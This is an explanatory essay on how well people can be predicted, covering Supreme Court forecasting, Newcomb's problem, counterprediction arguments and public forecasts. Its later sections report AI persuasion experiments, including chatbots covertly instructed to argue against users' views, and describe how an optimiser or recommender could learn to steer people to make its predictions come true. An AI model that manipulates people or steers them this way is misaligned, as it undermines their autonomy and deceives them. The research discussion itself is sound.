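The US Supreme Court offers some of the best tests of predictions about named people. Its nine justices usually decide whether to uphold or reverse a lower court's ruling, their votes are public, and most have written many opinions. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, predicted almost two centuries of votes using only information available before each decision, such as the type of case, the court it came from, and how often each justice had voted to reverse. Their model got 71.9 per cent of votes and 70.2 per cent of case outcomes right. Over the last century of the data, it beat the best simple baseline by only about 5 per cent.

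In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a newer model on fifteen years of decisions, legal filings and oral arguments (the hearings at which justices question the lawyers). The table compares the model's results for the term that began in October 2024 with those of a crowd of human forecasters.

| Predictor | Votes | Case outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd | 80% | 76% |

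For predicting one named person, the votes column matters more, and the humans did better there. The model did better on outcomes, but in a term of 70 cases its lead of six percentage points is only about four cases. A useful baseline for outcomes is the share of cases won by the side that brought the appeal, which Feldman (2026) puts at 66 per cent or more. Feldman also explains why the two columns can differ. A model can get most of the votes right and still miss the outcome if it is wrong about the justices who tip the majority, or get the outcome right despite being wrong about several votes that don't affect it. Individual human forecasters can do better than the crowd. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the best players in a long-running prediction game got up to 85 per cent of cases right.

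Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without the oral arguments and found that the arguments helped a great deal in predicting Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but hardly at all in predicting Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. The model was right about 90 per cent of the cases decided in June, which are often the most controversial. These cases tended to divide the justices along familiar political lines, so their general views were a good guide to their votes. Criminal procedure cases were much harder to predict.

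Language models may rely too heavily on those political lines. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case from the following term. Much of their accuracy on individual justices came from the usual split between conservatives and liberals. The models predicted too many split decisions, especially in politically important cases that the Court settled on narrow technical grounds. Knowing what a justice wants the law to be doesn't show whether they will use a particular case to change it.

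Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested how well language models could predict a justice's position from the justice's views, without their name. They gave ten models the facts of a case, the main legal question and a profile of one justice's legal philosophy, based on that justice's earlier opinions. Each of the 110 cases appeared twice, once for the justice who wrote the majority opinion and once for a justice who wrote the dissent, so a model that did not use the profile would be right half the time. The models averaged 61.7 per cent, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2 per cent.

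Without a profile, the models gave the majority's answer 91 per cent of the time, possibly because they had memorised some of the rulings. With a profile, their accuracy rose from 9 to 41 per cent on dissenters and fell from 91 to 83 per cent on majority authors. So the profiles contained useful information, but the models still got most dissenters wrong.

Other public figures are easiest to predict when rules limit their options in a similar way. A US president who receives a bill from Congress normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and an unsigned bill usually becomes law after that. If the president has promised to veto the bill and would lose support by backing down, a forecaster can be fairly confident of a veto. The president's remarks about the bill to a reporter that evening are harder to predict, because no rule limits them to a few options.

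### How accurate a predictor has to be

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows that even slight accuracy can matter. A woman sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected her to take that box alone. She knows all this, but not what it predicted.

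Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it would be evidence for. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice a person makes. The expected values are

closed box alone: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher expected value if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. It could probably be that accurate using a person's known views, without simulating anyone. For example, someone who has argued online for taking one box is probably more likely to take one. If a predictor were as accurate here as Zheng's models were on average about justices, taking one box would have an expected value of $617,000, and taking both $384,000.

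The threshold depends on the prizes. If the open box contained $900,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. The predictor's accuracy must also come from telling people apart. If 60 per cent of people take both boxes, a predictor that expects everyone to take both is right 60 per cent of the time, but nobody finds the million. With the original prizes, people who take one box do better on average only if their chance of finding the million is more than 0.1 percentage points higher than that of people who take both.

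Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because her choice can't change what is already in the box. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. On this view, the predictor's accuracy makes no difference to what she should do. Defenders of taking one box reply that people who do so usually leave much richer. Causal decision theorists answer that those people were offered more money, and that each of them could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

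If the predictor uses only her known views, evidential reasoning may also favour taking both boxes. Suppose she has defended taking one box for years and knows that the predictor has read only her essays. Her final choice then gives her no new evidence about what is in the closed box, because she already knows everything the prediction was based on. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. It would fail if the predictor could also detect a last-minute change of mind, which it couldn't do from her published views alone.

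## When the person knows of the prediction or resists it

In Newcomb's problem, a person knows that a predictor has forecast her choice, but not what the forecast was. If she found out, she could deliberately do something else. A person or device that acts against predictions in this way is called a counterpredictive agent.

People can react to a prediction even if nobody announces it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, and may avoid one by driving more carefully. This driver only wants to stay safe, but Scriven was mainly interested in people who want to prove the predictor wrong.

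### Working out the prediction and doing the opposite

Scriven argued that a person can defy a prediction without hearing it. Suppose a predictor is working out whether the woman will order tea or coffee at 3:20. If she knows what information it has and can do the same calculation in time, she will reach the same answer and can order the other drink.

She must also care more about surprising the predictor than about what she drinks. Let v_i be the value to her of option i if the predictor expects it, and u the extra value of doing something unexpected. Scriven's condition is

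u > max v_i − min v_i

If a woman values coffee at £3 and tea at £2, she will always avoid the predicted drink only if surprising the predictor is worth more than £1 to her. For most choices, most people don't value surprising the predictor enough to give up the option they prefer. For example, a bride won't skip her wedding because a friend tells her that day that she is about to get married.

In Scriven's proof, the person has the same information as the predictor and wants to make its prediction false. If the information implies that she will order coffee, she knows the predictor will expect coffee, so she orders tea. If it implies tea, she orders coffee. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because she can work it out for herself. Predicting the opposite of the first answer doesn't help either. Lewis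 and Richardson point out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that she can duplicate any number of reversals, then contradict the predictor's final answer.

The argument has exceptions. If one predictor says tea and another says coffee, she has to prove one of them right. A predictor can also succeed if it has information she doesn't know it has. Suppose she thinks it has only her past orders, which point to coffee, but it also knows she wants to prove it wrong. It can then predict tea. Scriven notes that using such an advantage tends to reveal it, so a predictor should save it for when the stakes are high.

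### Why both sides can't finish

Lewis and Richardson rejected Scriven's conclusion because his argument has a hidden assumption about computing power. The predictor must have enough to finish its prediction, since otherwise its failure shows only that this particular predictor is too weak. The woman must have enough to duplicate that prediction, since otherwise she can't contradict it. Scriven's argument assumes that both conditions hold at once when the two are matched against each other. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise, and they found no reason to believe it.

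The difficulty is that each side's task depends on the other's. The predictor has to work out the result of her calculation, and she has to work out the result of the predictor's. Suppose that following the other side's calculation takes at least one step more than that calculation itself. If the predictor can do P steps and the woman can do A, they need

P ≥ A + 1 for the predictor to finish

A ≥ P + 1 for the woman to finish

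No pair of numbers satisfies both. If she can do 1,000 steps and the predictor can do 1,001, the predictor finishes and she doesn't, so it predicts her drink correctly. If she can do 1,002, she finishes and the predictor has to guess. If they can do the same number, neither finishes.

The Compatibility Premise would be true if both sides had good enough shortcuts. For example, if each needed only 100 steps plus half of the other side's total, both could finish in 200 steps. But then a predictor that had perfect information and made no mistakes would finish its calculation and still be wrong. Lewis and Richardson concluded that Scriven had really shown the premise to be false.

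Two weaker claims still hold: for any person trying to avoid prediction, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict them, and for any predictor, there could be a person with enough computing power to escape it. Neither claim implies that some person could escape every possible predictor, just as every number has a larger one but no number is the largest.

Scriven might reply that the woman could have no limit on her calculations and put off ordering until she had finished them. But then the predictor could be unlimited too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both would have to calculate forever, and she would never order. Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

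A woman with only her own brain and a few minutes to decide would have little chance of reproducing a powerful optimiser's prediction of her choice. She would need a computer comparable to the optimiser's and a good idea of what it knew about her. The optimiser might still fail to finish its prediction in time, particularly if her decision were computationally irreducible. It would then have to guess, and she would also be guessing if she tried to anticipate its answer.

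### When the predictor has to reveal its answer

More computing power doesn't help if the predictor has to tell the person what it expects. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. A simple computer program could do this without chance or free will.

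Suppose a predictor has to enter which light will flash, red or green, and whichever it enters, the other one flashes. With unlimited computing power, it could calculate the result of each entry perfectly, but it still couldn't enter a correct prediction.

The predictor can still know what will happen. If it plans to enter "red", it can correctly write "green" on a piece of paper that the box never reads. Someone who sees it enter "red" can also predict the green light. A correct prediction is impossible only when it must also be the input that the box contradicts.

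People can behave like the box, at least in simple cases. Scriven imagined someone guessing aloud whether a man would turn his head left or right, and the man then turning it the other way. Repeated random guesses can test the objection that a perfectly informed predictor might have made a different prediction, which the man couldn't have resisted. Each guess has an even chance of matching that predictor's answer, so if he contradicts ten in a row, the chance that none of them matched is only 1 in 1,024.

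### Whether anyone could know enough

Ismael's box seems to conflict with Laplace's idea that complete knowledge of the present would reveal the future. If the universe is deterministic, a predictor that knew everything should be able to predict the box correctly. Ismael replies that determinism doesn't imply that such a predictor could exist, because the future follows from the total state of the world, and no part of the world can have that information.

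In Newton's physics, a predictor can't deduce the future from a list of every object it has found, because an object missing from the list could exert a force that changes what happens next. The predictor would also need to know that nothing else exists, and it couldn't learn this from the list, however many objects it added.

Relativity creates a different obstacle. Something happening now 1.1 billion kilometres away could affect the box in about an hour, but news of it would take just as long to arrive. The predictor therefore can't get all the information that determines the result in time to make a prediction and enter it. The same obstacle would prevent anyone from foreseeing the first flash of a supernova.

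Ismael adds that even a predictor with all the relevant facts about the past would face a problem, because its own prediction helps cause what the box does. This second point explains the box's behaviour better than the first. A sturdy box on a table will almost certainly work as designed and make the announced prediction wrong, whatever is happening a billion kilometres away.

The difficulty of knowing the total state can't fully explain why the predictor fails. In Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, the main objection to that explanation is that a predictor might guess the missing facts. If it guessed the total state correctly, knew the laws and calculated without mistakes, its prediction ought to be right, but the box would still contradict it. Dorst also imagines a small universe made of a grid of cells with clearly marked edges, where an inhabitant might be able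 to inspect everything.

Dorst's own explanation is that the laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, including what the box will do. So if the box is going to contradict a predictor's calculation, the predictor can't have had the right summary. Dorst accepts that this explanation works only if facts about the future don't exist yet, and many philosophers think they do. None of these explanations gives the predictor a way to beat a working box.

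### Predictors inside and outside the world

Takács compares two other explanations in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers distinguish a predictor inside the universe from an imaginary observer outside it. The inside predictor's answer is a physical event, so it can affect what happens next, while the outside observer's answer can't. If the inside predictor is going to enter "red", the outside observer can take that into account and correctly predict a green light.

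On this view, the contradiction arises only if the predictor is inside the universe and the agent learns the prediction and tends to do the opposite. Even a predictor inside the universe could be right if the agent never learned the prediction, so the agent's behaviour isn't unpredictable in itself.

According to Takács, Victor Gijsbers disagrees, arguing that being outside the universe makes no difference if the observer uses the same method of calculation as a predictor inside it. An agent that can run that method on itself can then do the opposite of what was predicted. Gijsbers connects this with the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

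Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, give a short proof of the same kind about agents. Suppose a program A could predict whether any agent S would choose 0 or 1 when given any input i, so that A(S, i) always equalled S(i). We could then build an agent R that takes the description of an agent p, uses A to predict what p would do if given its own description, and chooses the opposite:

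R(p) = 1 − A(p, p)

If the input p is R's own description, then R(R) = 1 − A(R, R). If A is always right, A(R, R) equals R(R), so R(R) = 1 − R(R). Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this, so an A that is always right can't exist. Any real program of this kind must, on some inputs, be wrong or never finish.

The proof rules out a single program that predicts every agent, but a different program might still predict R. It also shows little about whether the woman is predictable, because she would behave like R only if she ran the predictor's program herself. Her deadline matters too, because a computer can always find out what a program does in a limited number of steps by running it for that many steps. If she has to order by 3:20, a fast enough computer could in principle follow everything she does before then, so the outcome depends, as before, on who has more computing power.

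Takács sides with Gijsbers, although Rummens has replied that the halting problem is too artificial for us to learn much from it about human agents. Takács also uses the neuroscientist Donald MacKay's argument that if a woman reads a perfect prediction of her own decision, reading it changes her brain, so the prediction may be out of date. This argument holds for her brain's exact state, but the change might not affect her decision. For example, reading that she is about to get married would change her brain without changing her decision to marry.

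### When an announced prediction can be right

Whether an announced prediction can be right depends on how the person responds to it. Let p be the probability that the predictor announces, and f(p) the probability that the person acts after hearing it. The announcement is correct if

p = f(p)

A value that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon studied whether public predictions could be correct in this way, as did Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to show that a correct prediction exists if the response is continuous and stays within fixed limits (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani about matters such as market prices, but the same reasoning applies to one person.

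For a single probability, we can see why without Brouwer's theorem. Since f(p) is always between 0 and 1, its graph starts on or above the line f(p) = p and ends on or below it. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere.

Suppose an app tells a woman how likely she is to go to the gym on Saturday. A high forecast makes her complacent, so her response is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. If the app announces 0.8, the real probability falls to 0.4. If it announces 0.4, the real probability is 0.6. The correct forecast satisfies

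p = 0.8 − 0.5p

1.5p = 0.8

p ≈ 0.53

If the app announces 53 per cent, she will go on roughly 53 per cent of such Saturdays. The app could find this figure by announcing 80 per cent and then repeatedly announcing the probability that its last forecast produced. Its forecasts would be 80, 40, 60, 50, 55 per cent and so on, each half as far from the correct figure as the one before.

A correct public forecast can be less useful than a secret one. Suppose she would go with probability 0.8 if she heard nothing. A secret forecast would then have an average logarithmic score of 0.72 bits, where lower is better. The public forecast of 0.53 scores almost 1 bit, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

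A strict contrarian goes to the gym whenever the announced probability is below 0.5 and stays at home otherwise, so f(p) is always 1 or 0. Announcing 1 makes her stay at home and announcing 0 makes her go, so no announcement is correct. The theorem doesn't apply because f jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5.

Scriven pointed out that voters can produce a similar jump. Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote if the published forecast showed her losing, but only 48 per cent if it showed her winning, because some of her supporters like to back the underdog. No published forecast of her share could then be right. If she would instead get 55 per cent when forecast to lose and 51 per cent when forecast to win, a forecast of 51 per cent would be correct.

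Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's method requires the forecaster to know how people respond to the forecast, including how far they believe it. Scriven added that one rich voter could commission the same research and use it to make the prediction fail. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

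Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can avoid some of these problems by choosing its announcements partly at random. The forecaster needs no advance information about how people respond, because it can learn from the outcomes. With enough data, its forecasts can match the outcomes on average, even if a slight change in the forecast abruptly changes how people respond.

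This may achieve little, as the strict contrarian shows. Suppose the app tosses a coin each week to choose between announcing 49 and 51 per cent. She goes to the gym when it announces 49 and stays at home when it announces 51. Over many weeks, she goes about half the time and the forecasts average about 50 per cent, so they look well calibrated when grouped together. But each forecast is off by 51 percentage points, and anyone who knew her rule could do much better by predicting the opposite outcome. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass demanding tests of calibration while explaining none of the variation in what people do.

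### Letting a coin decide

A person can also avoid prediction by choosing at random, without knowing anything about the predictor. Suppose she lets a fair coin choose between tea and coffee. If the predictor says "tea" with probability q, and the coin is independent of everything the predictor knows, the chance that it is right is

q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5

A very capable predictor might foresee an ordinary coin toss from the way she throws it. She could use a quantum device instead, such as one that sends a particle of light along one of two equally likely paths. On the standard view of quantum mechanics, no earlier fact determines which path the particle takes, so even a predictor with unlimited intelligence would be right only half the time.

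With n equally likely options, the predictor is right on average only once in n attempts. Scriven gave a Cold War example in which the Soviet Union could attack either of two American cities. If the United States put all its missile defences in the right city, they would have a 75 per cent chance of working. A random choice between the two cities would reduce that chance to 37.5 per cent, and adding three more targets would reduce it to 15 per cent.

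If the woman decides on 1 December to let a quantum device choose which of two friends to visit on 14 March, only the choice of friend becomes unpredictable. Before she uses the device, nobody can do better than an even guess, but a predictor may still be very confident that she will visit one of the two. If she uses the device on the morning of the visit, a predictor that sees the result can tell where she is going several hours ahead.

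She also has to follow the device. Suppose it picks tea or coffee with equal probability, but she prefers coffee and orders it one in five times that the device picks tea. She will then order coffee 60 per cent of the time, so a predictor that always predicts coffee will be right 60 per cent of the time. If coffee is worth £1 more to her than tea, following the device every time leaves her worse off by an average of 50p per drink than always ordering coffee.

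Lewis and Richardson stress that randomising isn't Scriven's strategy. A person who decides by tossing a coin is only as unpredictable as the coin, and this wouldn't show that human behaviour is unpredictable in a way that physical systems are not.

### Trying to be random unaided

People who try to make random choices in their heads usually leave patterns. Researchers have studied this with a game called matching pennies, in which a person secretly chooses heads or tails and a machine tries to guess which. The machine gets a point if it is right, and otherwise the person does. If the person really chose at random, neither side would have an advantage. Satat writes in *Mind Reader* that people find it extremely hard to make choices that are independent of one another.

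In the 1950s, D. W. Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a machine from telephone relays to play this game. According to *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, its purpose was to explore computers that could adjust to a changing environment, which might help telephone companies serve customers with changing needs. Claude Shannon then built a simpler version, which he described in a 1953 memo quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*.

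Shannon's machine kept track of eight situations. Each consisted of whether the person won or lost a round, whether they then repeated or changed their choice, and whether they won or lost the next round. For each situation, the machine recorded whether the person then repeated or changed their choice. According to the memo, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine chose at random unless it had found a pattern and the person had repeated that pattern at least twice.

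Even one habit would give the machine an advantage. Suppose a person who has just won twice with the same choice changes it 70 per cent of the time. If this situation comes up in one round in eight, and the person chooses at random in all the others, the machine can be right in 0.125 × 0.7 + 0.875 × 0.5, or 52.5 per cent of rounds.

Shannon's machine reportedly beat most people (*What writing a failed rock paper scissors program taught me*, 2025). *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines* found that, in computer simulations, Shannon's machine also beat Hagelbarger's more complicated one, and another simple predictor beat both. A later AI program, which kept updating a model of how its opponents were reasoning, beat 27 of 30 human volunteers. If the volunteers had chosen at random, the program would have had less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of winning at least that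 many matches.

A program can win 90 per cent of long matches by exploiting small patterns in a person's choices, even if those patterns hardly help it predict any one choice. If each match lasted 200 rounds, the program would need to be right in only about 55 per cent of them to win that often. At that accuracy, a calibrated predictor's average logarithmic score would be 0.99 bits per choice, so almost all the uncertainty about any single choice would remain.

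Someone who knew how Shannon's machine worked could use Scriven's strategy against it. They could keep track of what it had stored for each situation, work out its next guess and choose the opposite. They would win every round in which the machine relied on a pattern, and about half of those in which it guessed at random.

A more powerful predictor's rules would be too difficult to follow by hand, but the person could then get help from something outside their head. Scriven thought it was fairly easy to invent a procedure that is no more predictable than a roulette wheel. For example, the woman could glance at a stopwatch and order tea if the hundredths of a second were even and coffee if they were odd. To foresee her order, the predictor would have to know to within a hundredth of a second when she would look.

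## Making a prediction come true by influencing the person

If a woman uses a stopwatch to choose randomly between tea and coffee, even a very intelligent predictor may be right only half the time. But if the predictor can make sure the café has no tea, she will probably order coffee. An optimiser that can act can arrange the situation so that one choice becomes likely and then predict that choice, without having to forecast what the person would do if left alone.

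Even what the woman says on 14 March can become predictable in this way. On 1 December, the predictor could offer her £500 to read a particular ten-word sentence aloud at 3:20 pm on 14 March. If she accepts, there might be a 90 per cent chance that she does it, whereas the chance of guessing a typical sentence of that length is about 1 in 36 quadrillion. The predictor doesn't need to know anything about the conversation she would otherwise have had.

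A predictor can change a person's options, as in the café example. It can also change what she believes or wants, perhaps by convincing her that coffee is healthier. Or it can watch what she does and make small corrections whenever she starts to depart from the prediction.

### Changing the options

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied how a default affected pension saving at a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join the company's savings plan. After that, the company automatically enrolled new employees and paid 3 per cent of their earnings into the plan, unless they opted out or chose another rate.

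Madrian and Shea compared employees who had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Of those hired in the year before the change, 37 per cent had joined the plan. Of those hired in the year after it, 86 per cent were in the plan. For a predictor that knows only these percentages, the average uncertainty about one employee is

before: −0.37 log2 0.37 − 0.63 log2 0.63 = 0.95 bits

after: −0.86 log2 0.86 − 0.14 log2 0.14 = 0.58 bits

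The uncertainty therefore fell by about 0.37 bits. Before the change, the best guess was that an employee hadn't joined, which was right 63 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the best guess was that they were in the plan, which was right 86 per cent of the time.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the earlier group had been eligible to join for only three months. But even a year later, only 49 per cent of that group were in the plan.

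The default also made information about a person less useful for predicting whether they would participate. Participation ranged from 13 to 68 per cent across pay bands in the earlier group, but only from 80 to 95 per cent in the later group.

Making an act more likely doesn't always make it easier to predict. Only 4.4 per cent of the earlier group contributed exactly 3 per cent of their earnings, compared with 65.1 per cent of the later group. Before the change, a predictor could have guessed that an employee would not contribute at that rate and been right 95.6 per cent of the time. After the change, the best guess was that the employee would, but it was wrong about a third of the time. Uncertainty about whether an employee would contribute exactly 3 per cent rose from 0.26 to 0.93 bits.

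Madrian and Shea suggest that many employees kept the 3 per cent default because they put off changing it, and that others took it as advice from the company. Changing the options can therefore also affect people's beliefs.

### Changing beliefs or wishes

Several large experiments have measured how well AI can persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) asked people how far they agreed with a political statement before and after discussing it with a language model. A conversation with GPT-4o moved their opinions 2.94 percentage points further than a written message from the same model. The conversation was therefore 41 per cent more persuasive than the message, which implies a total effect of about 10 points. Around 40 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

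*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human experts in 18,978 conversations. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the AI moved people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. In one experiment, the persuaders asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, 14.7 points more than the canvassers did.

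Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether conversations with AI could get people to sign real petitions. They recruited 14,779 British adults, and the conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

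The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign the petition. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but affected signing mainly among those who already did. Changing someone's opinion therefore won't necessarily produce the act a predictor is aiming for.

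These experiments measured shifts in averages, which are much easier to produce than a reliable act by one named person. An effect of 19.7 points means about 20 more people in every 100 signed, while the other 80 either would have signed anyway or still didn't sign. If persuasion raised the signing rate from 20 to 40 per cent, the uncertainty about whether one person would sign would rise from 0.72 to 0.97 bits. If it raised the rate from 75 to 95 per cent, the uncertainty would fall from 0.81 to 0.29 bits. Persuasion is therefore most useful to a predictor when the person is already likely to act.

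The researchers also paid people to have these conversations, which a persuader usually can't do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they instructed one group's chatbots to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks later, the group's attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point of support for a specific proposal. Another group had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

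The hidden persuasion had little effect, partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the subject. Across 92,308 chat sessions, 40 per cent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, their attitudes moved by only about 0.057 standard deviations on average. Tadepalli likewise finds no evidence that AI is persuading people outside studies on anything like the scale seen in them.

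AI Impacts suggests that people may be harder to manipulate than some fear, because a machine that can't emulate someone's brain can't test messages on a copy of it first. In the experiments, AI produced substantial average effects without emulating anyone. Finding words that would almost certainly make one particular person act is much harder, and none of these experiments came close to it.

### Correcting course

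A predictor that stays in contact with the person can fix problems as they arise, so it doesn't need to know in advance what will go wrong. Suppose that in each of the 15 weeks before 14 March, there is a 5 per cent chance that something will upset the woman's plan to read the sentence, such as a clashing appointment. If the predictor does nothing, the plan survives with probability 0.95^15, or 0.46. If it fixes four in five of these problems, the weekly risk falls to 1 per cent and the plan survives with probability 0.99^15, or 0.86.

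Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, studied this kind of adjustment in an economic model. They point out that short-range predictions can partly replace long-range ones if people can change their decisions over time.

A controller's corrections can make even a chaotic system predictable. According to AI Impacts, the corrections must be of the same kind as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and they must arrive before the errors grow too large.

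The chaotic rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) shows how this works. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, but a small error roughly doubles at every step, so 0.751 becomes 0.748 and then 0.754. Now suppose a controller can measure x and make small changes to the number 4. When x is 0.751, replacing 4 with 4.011 for one step gives

4.011 × 0.751 × 0.249 ≈ 0.750

If each measurement is accurate to 0.0001, x will be at most about 0.0002 from 0.75 after each correction, and the errors won't build up. The controller can therefore predict x a million steps ahead. A forecaster with the same measurements but no way to intervene would lose track of x after about 13 steps.

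This is a simple case of a method that Ott, Grebogi and Yorke introduced in 1990. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles, any of which it would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. The controller chooses one, waits for the system to come close to it, and then makes small adjustments to keep the system there. The method relies on cycles the system already has, so it can't produce arbitrary behaviour.

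The corrections also have to arrive in time. *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems* divides the delay into measurement time, calculation time, and the system's response time. In the inferior olive, where errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds, a total delay of 50 milliseconds would let an error grow to between 32 and about 1,000 times its original size.

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information that a controller needs, and *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) extends it to some chaotic systems. In the basic case, if errors double at every step in one direction, the controller needs at least one bit per step. The controller can collect these bits gradually, whereas a forecaster that can't intervene would need all of them in its first measurement.

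Kawan shows that a controller may need less information if it only has to keep the system within a region, and none if the system stays there by itself. Similarly, someone who wants a woman to keep going to work each morning may not have to do anything.

### Whether a brain could be steered

In a forum discussion of Heninger's pinball example, one participant argued that a good player doesn't need long-range forecasts. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers and repeatedly send it up the same ramps, so they only have to predict its path until they next touch it. The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which can swing chaotically but will stay upright if vibrated fast enough.

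AI Impacts argues that nobody could control a brain completely in this way. If chaos amplifies the random motion of molecules until it affects behaviour, a controller would have to correct that motion more than once a second with precise microscopic inputs inside the brain, which an advert or a text message can't provide. But if that motion averages out inside the brain, the main uncertainty comes from the person's surroundings, and AI Impacts accepts that someone else might be able to control those.

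These arguments are compatible, because most predictions don't require complete control. AI Impacts gives a good reason to doubt that anyone could dictate every thought and movement. But a café owner can rule out a tea order by not stocking tea, without acting directly on the customer's brain. The forum participant's argument is strongest for acts like this, where the controller can influence whatever decides the outcome. It is much weaker for a closely balanced choice that random brain activity settles in a fraction of a second, unless the controller can remove one of the options.

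### Predictions that change their own data

An optimiser can also influence people through its predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an example of the opposite effect. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers may switch to it and make it busy.

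Let D(θ) be the data that result when people live with the predictions of model θ, and let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average error on data D. Perdomo and colleagues call a model θ* performatively stable if, for every other model θ,

Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*))

Once θ* is in use, no other model fits the resulting data better, so retraining on those data would leave θ* unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)), which accounts for how each model would change the data.

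Suppose a video app predicts whether a woman will watch a cookery video or a travel video. She likes both equally, but the app gives more space to whichever it expects her to choose. If it predicts cookery with probability q, she chooses cookery with probability

0.1 + 0.8q

A forecast of 0.5 is stable, because she then chooses cookery half the time. Its average squared error is 0.25. But if the app forecasts cookery with certainty, she chooses it 90 per cent of the time, and the error falls to 0.10.

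Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide such an improvement into learning, which is predicting people as they are, and steering, which is changing them or their situation to make them easier to predict. If the woman went on choosing each video half the time, a forecast of certainty would have an error of 0.50, twice that of the honest forecast. Steering then reduces the error by 0.40, to 0.10.

A predictor scored by squared error normally does best by reporting its actual estimate, but this is no longer guaranteed when the forecast affects the outcome. A system that tries different forecasts and keeps those with the smallest errors could therefore learn to make people more predictable, even if nobody intended it to.

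Ordinary retraining would not find the better forecast here. If the app first forecasts a 60 per cent chance of cookery, she chooses it 58 per cent of the time. After retraining, it forecasts 58 per cent, and she chooses cookery 56.4 per cent of the time. Further retraining moves the forecast towards 50 per cent, which has the largest average error of any forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods for finding stable models can settle on the worst model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that keep learning from new data also converges to stability. So whether a system learns to steer depends on how it learns as well as what it is rewarded for.

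### Evidence from recommendations

The video app is a simple recommender system, which chooses what to show each user. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that people are more likely to watch a video if the system displays it prominently. Displaying a video prominently can therefore make a prediction that someone will watch it come true, without changing what that person likes.

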